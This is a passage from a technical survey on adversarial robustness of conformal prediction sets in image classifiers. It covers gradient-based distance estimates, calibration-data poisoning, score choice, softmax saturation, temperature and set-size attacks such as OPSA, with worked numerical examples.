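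The two questions can have different answers for the same input. In the three-label example, the difference between the logits of A and B is log(0.62/0.30) = 0.726. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so the gradient of the logit difference is (4.60, −2.81), with an ℓ2 norm of 5.39. Dividing the difference by this norm gives an estimated distance to a tie of 0.135. For A and C the distance is 0.295, so B is the label closest to overtaking A. At a budget of 0.06, an attacker can remove B from the set but cannot change the top label. At 0.20, the attacker can make B the top label but cannot remove A from the set.

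Guarantees for the top label have the same form but a larger denominator. Hein and Andriushchenko divide the logit gap by the largest norm of the gradient difference anywhere in a ball. The result is a guaranteed radius as long as it does not exceed the ball's radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a local estimate instead of a proven constant. In the paper's tests on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack within the budget but could formally certify only 62–82% of these rejections, because the local estimate was too low for the certificate in the rest.

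### When the threshold itself moves

The membership test treats q as fixed, which is correct for an attack on the test input. The defender computes q from the calibration scores before that input arrives, so changing the input does not change q.

Zargarbashi and colleagues instead consider an attacker who can alter up to k calibration examples, either by perturbing their inputs within a ball or by changing their labels. When lower scores are better, the attacker aims to lower the threshold q so that future prediction sets exclude more true labels.

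The ten calibration scores from the first example show the effect. For a target of 80%, q was the ninth-lowest score, 0.62, and the eighth was 0.48. If an attacker lowers the 0.62 to anything below 0.48, q becomes 0.48. The label cat had a score of 0.335, so its slack drops from 0.285 to 0.145. Its estimated distance is roughly halved, although neither its score nor its gradient changes. Every label on every later input loses the same 0.14 of slack. An attacker who alters k examples can lower q by at most k places in the sorted list. For very small perturbations, q moves by exactly as much as the score of the calibration example that sets it, so the gradient norm of that score gives a first estimate of the shift.

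A defender can move q in the other direction. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) proposes two methods that use proven bounds instead of gradients. The first leaves q unchanged and replaces each test score with a lower bound on its value under attack. The second replaces each calibration score with an upper bound, which raises q, and then uses ordinary test scores. The higher threshold gives labels in the set more slack, making them harder to remove, but it also brings labels outside the set closer to entering.

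## How the choice of score changes the gradient norm

Replacing the score 1 − p_y with −log p_y gives exactly the same prediction sets after recalibration, but it changes the gradient norm and the estimated distance of every label whose score is not close to the threshold.

### Same sets, different gradients

Let φ be a strictly increasing function, and replace every score s by φ(s), for the calibration examples and the test input alike. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) proves that no prediction set changes. The function keeps the calibration scores in order, so if q was the k-th smallest old score, φ(q) is the k-th smallest new one. The new set contains the labels with φ(s(x,y)) ≤ φ(q). Because φ is strictly increasing, these are exactly the labels with s(x,y) ≤ q. (If there are too few calibration examples for the target,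 both scores give the full list.)

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, state the result for any function that never decreases, which is slightly too general. Suppose φ is flat between 0.6 and 0.8 and strictly increasing elsewhere. In the first example, φ maps the threshold of 0.62 and dog's score of 0.755 to the same value, so dog joins cat in the set. Flat stretches can only add labels, so they don't reduce coverage.

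The gradient does change. By the chain rule,

∇φ(s) = φ′(s) ∇s,

so the gradient norm is multiplied by φ′(s). The slack becomes φ(q) − φ(s), which by the mean value theorem equals φ′(t)(q − s) for some t between s and q. Dividing the new slack by the new gradient norm gives the new estimated distance:

d̂_new = d̂_old · φ′(t)/φ′(s).

As the slack goes to zero, t approaches s, so if φ′ is continuous and positive, the ratio approaches 1 and the two estimates agree. Far from the threshold, the ratio can be any positive number. The true distance is the same for both scores, because a perturbation moves φ(s) across φ(q) exactly when it moves s across q.

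Multiplying all scores by 100 makes every gradient norm 100 times larger and leaves every estimated distance as it was. The slack and the gradient norm must therefore come from the same score. For curved functions such as the logarithm, even the estimated distance depends on the choice. The three-label example, where a label needs a probability of at least 0.25, gives these ℓ2 distances:

| Label | Probability | Distance from 1 − p | Distance from −log p | Distance from −log(p/(1 − p)) |
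|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.285 | 0.433 | 0.288 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.412 | 0.221 | 0.240 |

All three scores give the set {A, B} and similar estimates for B, which is close to the threshold. The estimate from 1 − p makes A easier to move across the threshold than C, but the estimates from the other two scores make C easier to move. At a budget of 0.25, only the estimate from 1 − p rules out an attack that adds C. The gradients at x don't determine which estimate is right, because that depends on how the network behaves between x and the threshold.

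### Saturation with two classes

With two classes and a linear logit, we can compute exactly how far an input must move to change its prediction set. Let the probability of a label be p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function and w has ℓ2 length 4. The gradient norm of the logit z = w·x + b is 4 everywhere, so the logit changes by at most 4 per unit of ℓ2 distance. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the gradient norm of the probability is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 at p = 0.5 and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1, an effect called saturation.

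An input with p = 0.99 has a logit of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, which must fall to 0 to reach a cut-off of 0.5. The logit's gradient norm is 4, so the true distance is 4.60/4 = 1.15. The gradient norm of the probability is 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0396 and the slack is 0.49, which gives an estimated distance of 12.4, almost eleven times the true distance. At a budget of 2, this gradient norm would imply that the probability can fall by at most 0.08, to 0.91, but an attacker can lower it to 0.03.

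This is partly predictable from the bound on the linearisation error. The gradient of p changes at a rate of up to β = 1.54 in this example, so a step along the gradient is guaranteed to move p in the right direction only for budgets below 2 × 0.0396/1.54 = 0.051. The estimated distance of 12.4 is far above this limit.

Saturation can also make the estimate too short. At p = 0.5 with a cut-off of 0.05, the gradient norm is 1 and the slack is 0.45, so the estimate is 0.45, but the true distance is log(19)/4 = 0.74. The estimate is too short because the sigmoid is steepest at the starting point and flattens toward the cut-off. In the first case, it was flat at the start and steepened.

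Using −log p as the score doesn't solve the problem, because its gradient norm, 4(1 − p), still vanishes as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99 with a cut-off of 0.5, it gives a distance of 17.1, which is a worse estimate than 1 − p gave. At p = 0.5 with a cut-off of 0.05, it gives 1.15, an overestimate, whereas 1 − p gave an underestimate. It does better for unlikely labels. At p = 0.01 with a cut-off of 0.5, the true distance is again 1.15, and the gradient of −log p estimates it as 0.99, while the probability gradient estimates 12.4.

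The logit is linear in x, so its gradient gives the exact distance in all of these cases. The prediction sets are the same as for 1 − p, because the logit is a strictly increasing function of the probability.

### The softmax gradient

With more than two labels, the formula already given for ∇p_y follows from two rates:

∂p_y/∂z_y = p_y(1 − p_y), and ∂p_y/∂z_k = −p_y p_k for k ≠ y.

Since 1 − p_y is the sum of the other probabilities, the same gradient is also a sum over rivals:

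∇p_y = p_y Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇z_y − ∇z_k).

The weights p_y p_k add up to p_y(1 − p_y), so

‖∇p_y‖\* ≤ p_y(1 − p_y) · max over k ≠ y of ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖\*.

The factor p_y(1 − p_y) is at most 1/4, and it falls to 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. The gradient of every label's probability is therefore tiny when the prediction is confident enough, however fast the logits change.

The matrix of the rates ∂p_y/∂z_k describes how all the probabilities respond to the logits. Luo and colleagues show that it stretches a change in the logits by a factor of at most 1/2 in the ℓ2 norm, and that the factor approaches 1/2 when two labels share nearly all the probability equally. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves the same constant for every ℓp norm. The constant holds at all inputs, so saturation cannot make it misleading. But it reflects the sensitivity at a tie, so it doesn't distinguish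 a confident input from an uncertain one.

Two inputs can have almost the same probabilities and very different logits. *Softmax is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) shows two CIFAR-100 images whose top labels have probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classifies the first image correctly but ranks the true label of the second 27th. The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which the paper uses as a measure of certainty, is 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second. These values show how much information the softmax can discard, but they don't measure distance to the threshold, since adding a positive constant to every logit raises them without changing any probability.

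Saturation makes some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that many images on which FGSM failed had a training loss below 10⁻⁸, where limited numerical precision can make the gradient unreliable. They attacked such images again, using the second most likely label to compute the loss. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation, this reduced accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 4/255 from 21.9% to 11.3%, with no change to the network.

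For prediction sets, there is a remedy that leaves the sets unchanged. The score −log(p_y/(1 − p_y)), the negative log-odds, is a strictly increasing function of 1 − p_y, and the gradient of the log-odds is

∇ log(p_y/(1 − p_y)) = Σ_{k≠y} [p_k/(1 − p_y)] (∇z_y − ∇z_k).

When the score is the log-odds, the weights add up to 1 at every level of confidence, so the gradient no longer contains the saturating factor. The log-odds should be computed directly from the logits, as z_y minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other classes' logits. This is because in standard 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17, and the log-odds can't be recovered from the rounded value.

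This estimate is still not exact with three or more labels, even if all the logits are linear in x, because the weights of the rival labels change as x changes. For linear logits, the log-odds are a concave function of x, so they never rise above their linear estimate. The estimated distance to the threshold is therefore an upper bound for a label in the set and a lower bound for a label outside it. Neither bound is guaranteed for real networks, because their logits are not linear in x.

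### Temperature

Many users divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, usually to bring the probabilities closer to the network's actual accuracy. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The gradient becomes

∇p_y = (1/T) p_y Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇z_y − ∇z_k),

with the probabilities computed at temperature T. Lowering T increases the factor 1/T, but for a confident prediction the product p_y(1 − p_y) shrinks much faster. The two-class input with a logit of 4.60 and a cut-off of 0.5 shows the effect:

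| Temperature | Probability | Gradient norm | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 | 613 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.040 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.166 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 0.715 | 0.163 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.095 | 1.19 |

The true distance is 1.15 in every row. As the temperature rises from 2 to 10, the gradient norm falls by almost half, but the estimated distance gets more accurate. At high temperatures the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, so the slack and the gradient shrink in proportion. At an exact tie between the two classes, the gradient norm is 1/T, so lowering the temperature increases it.

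Defensive distillation, an early defence against attacks, trained a network at a high temperature T and then ran it at a temperature of 1. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that this makes the inputs to the softmax larger by a factor of T, so the gradients vanish. Dividing the logits by T restored the gradients, and the network was no more secure than a standard one. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training at high temperatures gives strong robustness against untargeted gradient-based attacks. Vanishing gradients disable this kind of attack, so its failure alone is weak evidence of robustness.

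With two classes, changing the temperature applies a strictly increasing function to the probability, so the sets stay the same. With three or more, a label's new probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) gives an example with two inputs, whose label probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (3/4, 1/4, 0). Any cut-off that admits the second input's second label, at 1/4, also admits all three labels of the first input. At a very high temperature, the second input's probabilities become roughly (1/2, 1/2, 0). A cut-off of 0.4 then admits two labels for the second input and none for the first, which no cut-off could do before.

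In practice, temperature scaling hardly changes the average set size for the score 1 − p_y. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) measured this size for six combinations of network and dataset, before and after choosing the temperature that best matched confidence to accuracy. It changed by at most 0.07 labels. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, it fell from 1.62 to 1.57 at a temperature of 1.52. This suggests that a temperature in this range affects the gradient norm much more than it affects the sets, although similar averages don't prove that the individual sets were the same.

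Other rescalings depend on the input by design. *On training locally adaptive CP* (2023) points out that the sets may change when the transformation varies from one input to another. Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply each score by a positive factor G(x), which grows with their measure of certainty. They show that this is equivalent to keeping the old score and giving each input its own threshold, q/G(x), where q comes from the rescaled calibration scores. An attacker can then move the threshold as well as the score, and the gradient has to include both effects:

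∇(G s) = G ∇s + s ∇G.

If the softmax is saturated, the first term is close to zero, but the second may not be. An estimate that treats G as a constant would omit the second term.

### Scores that jump

All the scores so far change continuously with the input. The score behind adaptive prediction sets (APS) does not. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) traces it to a 2020 paper by Romano and colleagues. In its simplest form, it ranks the labels from most to least likely and adds up the probabilities from the top down to and including y:

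s(x,y) = sum of p_k over all labels k ranked at or above y.

Suppose a classifier gives cat a probability of 0.50, dog 0.26 and truck 0.24. Their APS scores are 0.50, 0.76 and 1.00, so a threshold of 0.80 gives the set {cat, dog}. If an attacker shifts a little more than 0.01 of probability from dog to truck, truck overtakes dog at about 0.25 each. At that point truck's score drops from 1.00 to about 0.75, dog's rises from about 0.75 to 1.00, and the set becomes {cat, truck}.

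The gradients at the clean input don't show this. Truck ranks last, so its score is the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1. Its gradient is therefore zero and its estimated distance is infinite. Dog's score is 1 minus truck's probability, and its gradient implies that the attacker has to lower truck's probability from 0.24 to below 0.20 to push dog out. But raising truck's probability above 0.25 also pushes dog out, and takes only a quarter of the change.

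When label j overtakes label y, the score of y jumps up by p_j, which equals p_y at the tie. The jump is the same size however close the input was to the tie, so for any constant L, some inputs are close enough that the score rises by more than L times the length of the perturbation. Even the largest gradient norm in the ball therefore cannot bound the change. The mean value theorem, which turned that maximum into a bound, applies only to scores without jumps.

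The usual randomised version of APS multiplies the label's own probability by a random number u between 0 and 1, but still adds the probabilities of all higher-ranked labels in full, so the jump of p_j remains for any u. The RAPS variant adds a fixed penalty for each rank below a chosen cut-off, so the score can also jump by that penalty when another label overtakes the one being scored. Qian and Xing analyse attacks using 1 − p_y instead of APS because it allows a more direct treatment.

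A first-order check for APS therefore has to start with the ranking. The ratio used earlier for the top label also estimates the distance to a tie between y and any other label. If no such tie lies within the budget, the APS score behaves like an ordinary smooth score, and its gradient norm has its usual meaning. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to make the score jump by crossing a tie. Averaging the score over random input noise removes the jumps, and applying the inverse normal distribution function to that average can then give a proven bound.

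Temperature also affects APS much more than it affects 1 − p_y. In Dabah and Tirer's test on CIFAR-100, the ResNet50's average APS set grew from 5.31 to 9.14 labels, while coverage stayed at the target. They prove that a temperature above 1 lowers the sum of the L largest probabilities for any L below the number of classes, unless all the probabilities are equal. The APS threshold therefore falls, but the scores on typical test images tend to fall further, so the sets include more labels.

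### A sigmoid on a single logit

Massena and colleagues use a score that has neither ranks nor a softmax:

s(x,y) = 1 − σ((z_y − b)/T),

where the user chooses the offset b and the temperature T. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so this score changes by at most 1/(4T) per unit of the logit. If the logit itself changes by at most L per unit of input distance, an attacker with budget ε can move the score by no more than εL/(4T). This is the kind of bound that APS cannot have.

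Raising T shrinks the bound, but it also shrinks the slacks, so the prediction sets don't become more robust. The score is the same strictly decreasing function of z_y for all inputs and labels, so every choice of b and T gives the same prediction sets as the score −z_y. The sigmoid also saturates when the logit is far from b, so the score avoids the jumps of APS but still has flat regions, while the raw logit has neither.

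Massena and colleagues compared the sigmoid score with the softmax score, 1 − p_y, on CIFAR-10 at a coverage target of 90%. Without protection against attacks, the sets of a ResNet50 averaged 1.144 labels with the sigmoid and 1.088 with the softmax. With guaranteed protection at an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, on a different network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, the sigmoid gave smaller sets, averaging 1.72 labels compared with 2.38 for the softmax. Part of this advantage probably comes from their bound on the softmax score, which assumes that one perturbation can raise the label's logit and lower all its rivals' logits by the maximum amount at once. This may be impossible. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), which protects its sets by adding random noise, found no improvement from using logits directly.

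A label's sigmoid score depends only on that label's logit, so it can change when the softmax scores do not. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0, and the sigmoid threshold corresponds to a logit of 0.5. The prediction set is then {cat, dog}. A perturbation that raises every logit by 1 adds truck to the set but leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. The gradient of a single logit is therefore the right one to use with a sigmoid score, although it is a poor guide to membership under a softmax score.

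## How far the whole set can grow or shrink

At a budget of 0.30, the estimated inner set of the three-label example is empty, but this does not mean an attacker can empty the prediction set. The attacker submits only one input, so a single perturbation has to make all the changes, and the one that removes A pushes B further in. For the same reason, the estimated outer set can contain more labels than the prediction set of any single attacked input.

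### One perturbation for all labels

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for classifiers that label every node of a graph. Counting the nodes that an attacker could flip one at a time assumes a different altered graph for each node, so the paper's method requires a single altered graph for all nodes. On Citeseer, a standard graph dataset, this raised the average number of feature changes covered by a robustness guarantee from 7 to 351.

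The improvement relies on each node depending only on its neighbourhood, so that attacks on distant nodes have to share one budget. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) points out that requiring the same perturbed input to attack every output may give no improvement if we know only a safe distance for each output. In an image classifier, every label's probability can depend on the whole image, so the attacker doesn't have to split the budget between regions. To tell whether one input change can move two labels together, we need the directions of their gradients as well as their safe distances.

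Softmax probabilities constrain these directions. As in the three-label example, their gradients always cancel:

∇p₁ + ∇p₂ + … + ∇p_K = 0.

Any perturbation that raises some probabilities lowers the others by the same total. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, proves a matching identity in which the derivatives of one probability with respect to all the logits sum to zero. The paper also shows that rounding can break this identity once the top label's probability rounds to 1. The computed label gradients of a very confident prediction may therefore not sum to zero.

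### When a group of labels can enter together

Let G be a group of labels and g_y the gradient of label y's score. Call m_y = s(x,y) − q the shortfall of label y, which is the negative of its slack. In the linear model, a perturbation δ puts the whole group in the set if m_y + ⟨g_y, δ⟩ ≤ 0 for every y in G. Such a δ exists within the budget ε exactly when

Σ w_y m_y ≤ ε ‖Σ w_y g_y‖\*

for every choice of weights w_y ≥ 0 that add up to one over G. Putting all the weight on one label gives the single-label test.

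One direction of the proof uses a weighted sum. If δ satisfies every label's inequality, then multiplying each inequality by its label's weight and adding them shows that the weighted shortfall is at most −⟨Σ w_y g_y, δ⟩, which cannot exceed ε times the dual norm of the weighted gradient.

For the converse, consider the largest shortfall that remains after the attack. It equals the largest weighted average of the remaining shortfalls, since all the weight can go on the worst label. The attacker therefore wants to achieve

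min over δ of max over w of Σ w_y (m_y + ⟨g_y, δ⟩).

The expression is linear in w and affine in δ, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets, so we can swap the minimum and the maximum by the minimax theorem. For fixed weights, the best δ lowers the sum by ε‖Σ w_y g_y‖\*, so the smallest achievable value is the maximum over w of Σ w_y m_y − ε‖Σ w_y g_y‖\*. The group can enter exactly when this maximum is zero or less.

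Two labels with opposite gradients provide a simple test of the condition. Suppose a two-class classifier gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, each gradient has norm 1, and a label needs 0.60 to be in the set. The shortfalls are 0.05 and 0.15, so a push of 0.05 adds the first label, and a push of 0.15 in the opposite direction adds the second. With weights of one half, the weighted shortfall is 0.10 but the weighted gradient is zero, so the condition fails at every budget. This is correct because the two labels cannot both have a probability of 0.60, which would make the total more than one.

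Two labels can both be in the set even when their gradients are opposite. If their probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30 and a label needs at least 0.40 to be included, the first is 0.30 above the threshold and the second is 0.10 below it. An input change that shifts 0.10 of probability from the first label to the second therefore puts both in the set.

In the linear model, a large enough budget admits a whole group of labels that start outside the set if one direction raises all their scores. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) proves that one direction raises several functions at once exactly when no weighted average of their gradients is zero. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) credits this condition to Désidéri (2012) and notes that the shortest of the weighted averages is itself such a direction.

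### The three-label example as a whole

In the three-label example, a label needs a probability of 0.25, and A, B and C start at 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. The table gives the shortest ℓ2 push for each goal and the probabilities that the linear model predicts at that point. (To expel a label, the attacker has to go slightly further than the distance shown.)

| Goal | Push | Probabilities of A, B, C | Resulting set |
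|---|---|---|---|
| Expel B | 0.050 | 0.683, 0.250, 0.067 | {A} |
| Expel A | 0.285 | 0.250, 0.576, 0.174 | {B} |
| Admit C | 0.412 | 0.190, 0.560, 0.250 | {B, C} |
| Have all three in | 0.420 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | {A, B, C} |
| Expel A and B | 1.354 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 | {C} |

The smallest push that adds C also removes A, so the set still has two labels. Adding C while keeping A takes a push of about 0.42 in a slightly different direction. At a budget of 0.415, the estimated outer set therefore contains all three labels, but in the linear model no single perturbation within that budget puts all three in the set.

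Expelling A and B together takes a push of about 1.35, although each alone needs at most 0.285. Their gradients point in almost opposite directions, so a push that expels one mostly helps keep the other in the set. The condition for expelling a group has the same form as before, with slacks in place of shortfalls. The required budget is largest with weights of 0.44 on A and 0.56 on B. With these weights, the weighted slack is 0.191, but the weighted gradient has a norm of only 0.141, compared with 1.3 and 1.0 for the separate gradients.

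Distances this large illustrate the geometry of the linear model but can't be used to predict how a real network behaves. A push of 1.35 is 27 times as long as the one that removes B from the set, and the gradients may change completely over that distance.

### Finding the perturbation and the group

Similar problems arise in multi-label classification, where a network decides separately whether each of several labels applies to an image. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) look for one small perturbation that changes some chosen labels and leaves others alone. They warn that reaching all the targets together may be impossible. One of their methods linearises the constraints and treats each as an equation. For the set of three above, all three probabilities would then have to equal 0.25, which is impossible because they would add up to 0.75 instead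 of 1.

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, keep the constraints as inequalities and prove that the shortest ℓ2 push is a combination of the constraint gradients with non-negative weights. In the example, the shortest push that leaves all three labels in the set is 0.10∇p_A + 1.25∇p_C. B's gradient has weight zero because B stays in the set without it. Their attack could change up to 10 of 20 labels in a chosen way. It often has to recompute the gradients and push again, since the linear model is accurate only near the input.

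An attacker who only wants to change as many labels as possible must also choose which group of labels to attack. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, show that choosing this group is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They build the group greedily, at each step adding one of the labels with the smallest ratio of margin to gradient norm, attacking the whole group, and recomputing the ratios at the new input. On four datasets with 16 to 27 labels, this flipped significantly more labels than picking the ones that were easiest to flip separately, especially when only small input changes were allowed. The ratio is useful for choosing the next label, but ranking the labels once at the original input misses how they interact.

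### A cap on the size of the set

For the score 1 − p_y, no attack can enlarge the set without limit. Angelopoulos and Bates write the set as all labels whose softmax probability is at least t = 1 − q. If n labels are in the set, their probabilities add up to at least nt and at most 1, so

n ≤ 1/t.

With t = 0.25, the set can have at most four labels, however many classes the classifier has. This limit holds for every perturbation and every network, and deriving it requires no gradient. The linear model also satisfies the limit, because with equal weights on all K labels the weighted gradient is zero, so the group condition requires t ≤ 1/K.

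The set also cannot become empty if t ≤ 1/K, because the most likely label has probability at least 1/K. In the three-label example, t is 0.25, which is below 1/3, so at least one label remains even at budgets where the estimated inner set is empty.

If the true label keeps a probability of p_y, the wrong labels share 1 − p_y, and at most (1 − p_y)/t of them can be in the set. Qian and Xing use a similar intuition to argue that adversarial training reduces set size under attack, because it tends to raise the true label's probability, which leaves less for the wrong labels.

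The cap also makes it easier to search for the largest set. With 100 classes and t = 0.25, the search in the linear model has to check about 3.9 million groups of four classes and no larger groups. With 1,000 classes, there are 41 billion groups of four, so a greedy search becomes attractive again.

The cap assumes a fixed threshold, and it usually rises if the defender calibrates on attacked examples. The cap also depends on the score. In the simplest form of APS, the n most likely labels have a total probability of at least n/K, so a set with threshold q can hold up to qK labels, or 80 out of 100 when q is 0.80. If the set contains every label whose logit exceeds a fixed threshold, there is no cap below K, because an attacker may be able to raise all the logits at once.

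### Attacking a smooth count

The number of labels in a set is a poor target for a gradient attack, because it stays constant until a label crosses the threshold and then jumps. Bao and colleagues replace it with a smooth count. They form sets from logits and add up

M = Σ_k σ((z_k − τ)/T),

where τ is the logit a label needs, σ is the sigmoid and T is a temperature. A label far above τ adds almost 1 and a label far below adds almost 0. As T approaches zero, M approaches the true number of labels, provided that no logit equals τ.

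A smooth count has a single gradient, so ε times the dual norm of that gradient is a first-order estimate of how much the count over all labels can change. In the three-label example, with a cut-off of 0.25 on the probabilities and T = 0.1, the smooth count is 1.75 and its gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 2.42. At a budget of 0.06, the linear estimate is a rise of 0.145, and a step along the gradient gives a rise of about 0.125 if the probabilities change linearly. The set is still {A, B} after this rise because no label has crossed the cut-off.

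Bao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the defender's coverage target and therefore does not know τ. Their attack, OPSA, uses the true label's own logit instead and maximises

Σ_k σ((z_k(x+δ) − z_y(x+δ))/T)

over perturbations in the budget, with a step-by-step search much like that of PGD.

With this substitution, the true label contributes exactly one half. At low temperatures, the rest of the sum counts the labels ranked above the true one, so the attack mainly pushes the true label down the ranking. If the calibration examples undergo the same attack, the sets grow, because covering the true labels then requires a threshold that also includes the higher-ranked labels. If the threshold is fixed, the attack may instead remove the true label from the set.

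The paper's toy example shows the difference. Four labels have logits of 3, 5, 3 and 0.6, and the first label is the true one. The attack changes the logits to 2.5, 5.5, 3.25 and 0.5. If a label needs a logit of at least 3 to be included, the set shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3} and loses the true label. The paper describes growth from {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3}, but no single logit threshold gives {1, 2} before the attack, because labels 1 and 3 have the same logit.

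### Set size and the true label

Bao and colleagues tested OPSA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a coverage target of 90%. They attacked both the calibration and the test images. The table compares average set sizes for networks adversarially trained with MART, an established method that emphasizes misclassified images, and with OPSA-AT, which trains on OPSA's own attacks.

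| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | OPSA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | OPSA-AT | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 8.65 | 35.14 | 35.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | OPSA-AT | 8.41 | 33.74 | 32.07 |
| mini-ImageNet | MART | 11.30 | 30.48 | 30.84 |
| mini-ImageNet | OPSA-AT | 17.02 | 27.39 | 27.55 |

Most of the growth already occurs under PGD, which attacks the true label and ignores set size. OPSA adds at most 0.36 labels for the MART networks, and it produces smaller sets than PGD for two of the OPSA-AT networks. The difference is probably small because both attacks lower the true label relative to the other labels. These experiments don't show how much a set-size attack could enlarge the sets when the threshold is fixed on clean data.

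An attack that causes more wrong answers can still produce smaller prediction sets. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, another adversarial training method, to 48.7%, while OPSA reduced it to 51.6%. But the average set had 2.66 labels under AutoAttack and 4.02 under OPSA. This is probably because AutoAttack needs only one wrong label to overtake the true one and gains nothing by pushing the true label further down. Liu and colleagues found that, compared with basic adversarial training, TRADES and MART improved accuracy under attack but often gave larger APS sets.

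With a fixed threshold, removing the true label from the set and enlarging the set can require different perturbations. If A is the true label in the three-label example, the shortest push that removes it is (−0.26, 0.11), which leaves {B}. The shortest push that produces a set of all three labels is (−0.38, −0.18), about 47 degrees away from the first. A defender can see that the three-label set is unusually large, but {B} looks like an ordinary confident prediction.

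## Whether small gradients go with robustness in trained networks

Researchers often claim that networks with small gradients at clean inputs resist attacks. This can mean that robust networks have smaller gradients than fragile ones, that a single network is most robust on the inputs where its gradient is smallest, or that training a network to have smaller gradients makes it more robust. These claims need different evidence. The first could be true without the third, because robust networks could have small gradients as a side effect of whatever makes them robust.

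Most of the studies below measure the gradient of the training loss, −log p_y for the true label y. The gradient norm of the score 1 − p_y equals p_y times the gradient norm of this loss. The two norms are nearly equal when the network is confident and right, but if the true label has a probability of 0.01, a loss gradient norm of 50 corresponds to a score gradient norm of 0.5. The studies also test whether the top label stays correct, so they provide only indirect evidence about prediction sets.

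### Large gradients before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the √d growth of first-order vulnerability by counting paths through an untrained network. The derivative of a logit with respect to one colour value is a sum over all paths from that input to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along it is off. In a fully connected network with d inputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_t, there are n₁ × … × n_t such paths. Standard initialisation gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. About half the ReLUs are on, which cancels the 2, so the expected square of one path's contribution is 1/(d n₁ ⋯ n_t). The cross terms between paths average to zero, so the expected square of the derivative is

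(n₁ ⋯ n_t) × 1/(d n₁ ⋯ n_t) = 1/d.

Each gradient entry is therefore about 1/√d in size, regardless of how wide the hidden layers are. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient stays near 1, but the ℓ1 norm grows like √d. Going from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 colour images raises √d from 55 to 443, so an ℓ∞ attacker with the same budget can move a logit eight times as far, to first order.

Training could in principle remove this effect. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained networks at each size. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew with √d, and vulnerability to attack rose with it, although clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training with PGD reduced this growth and, when strong enough, eliminated it.

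The gradient may shrink as the input moves, so a large first-order estimate does not prove that the label flips. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) show that the gradient rarely shrinks enough to prevent a flip in random two-class convolutional networks with smooth activations. With high probability, the output's absolute value is at most a constant a, the gradient norm is at least a constant C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The norm therefore stays at or above 2C/3, so following the gradient over that distance changes the output by at least 4a/3, enough to reverse its sign. They also prove that a single gradient step is enough with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the required change is about 1/√d of the input's norm. The proof assumes random weights and a fixed number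 of layers, so it doesn't cover trained networks.

### Comparing networks

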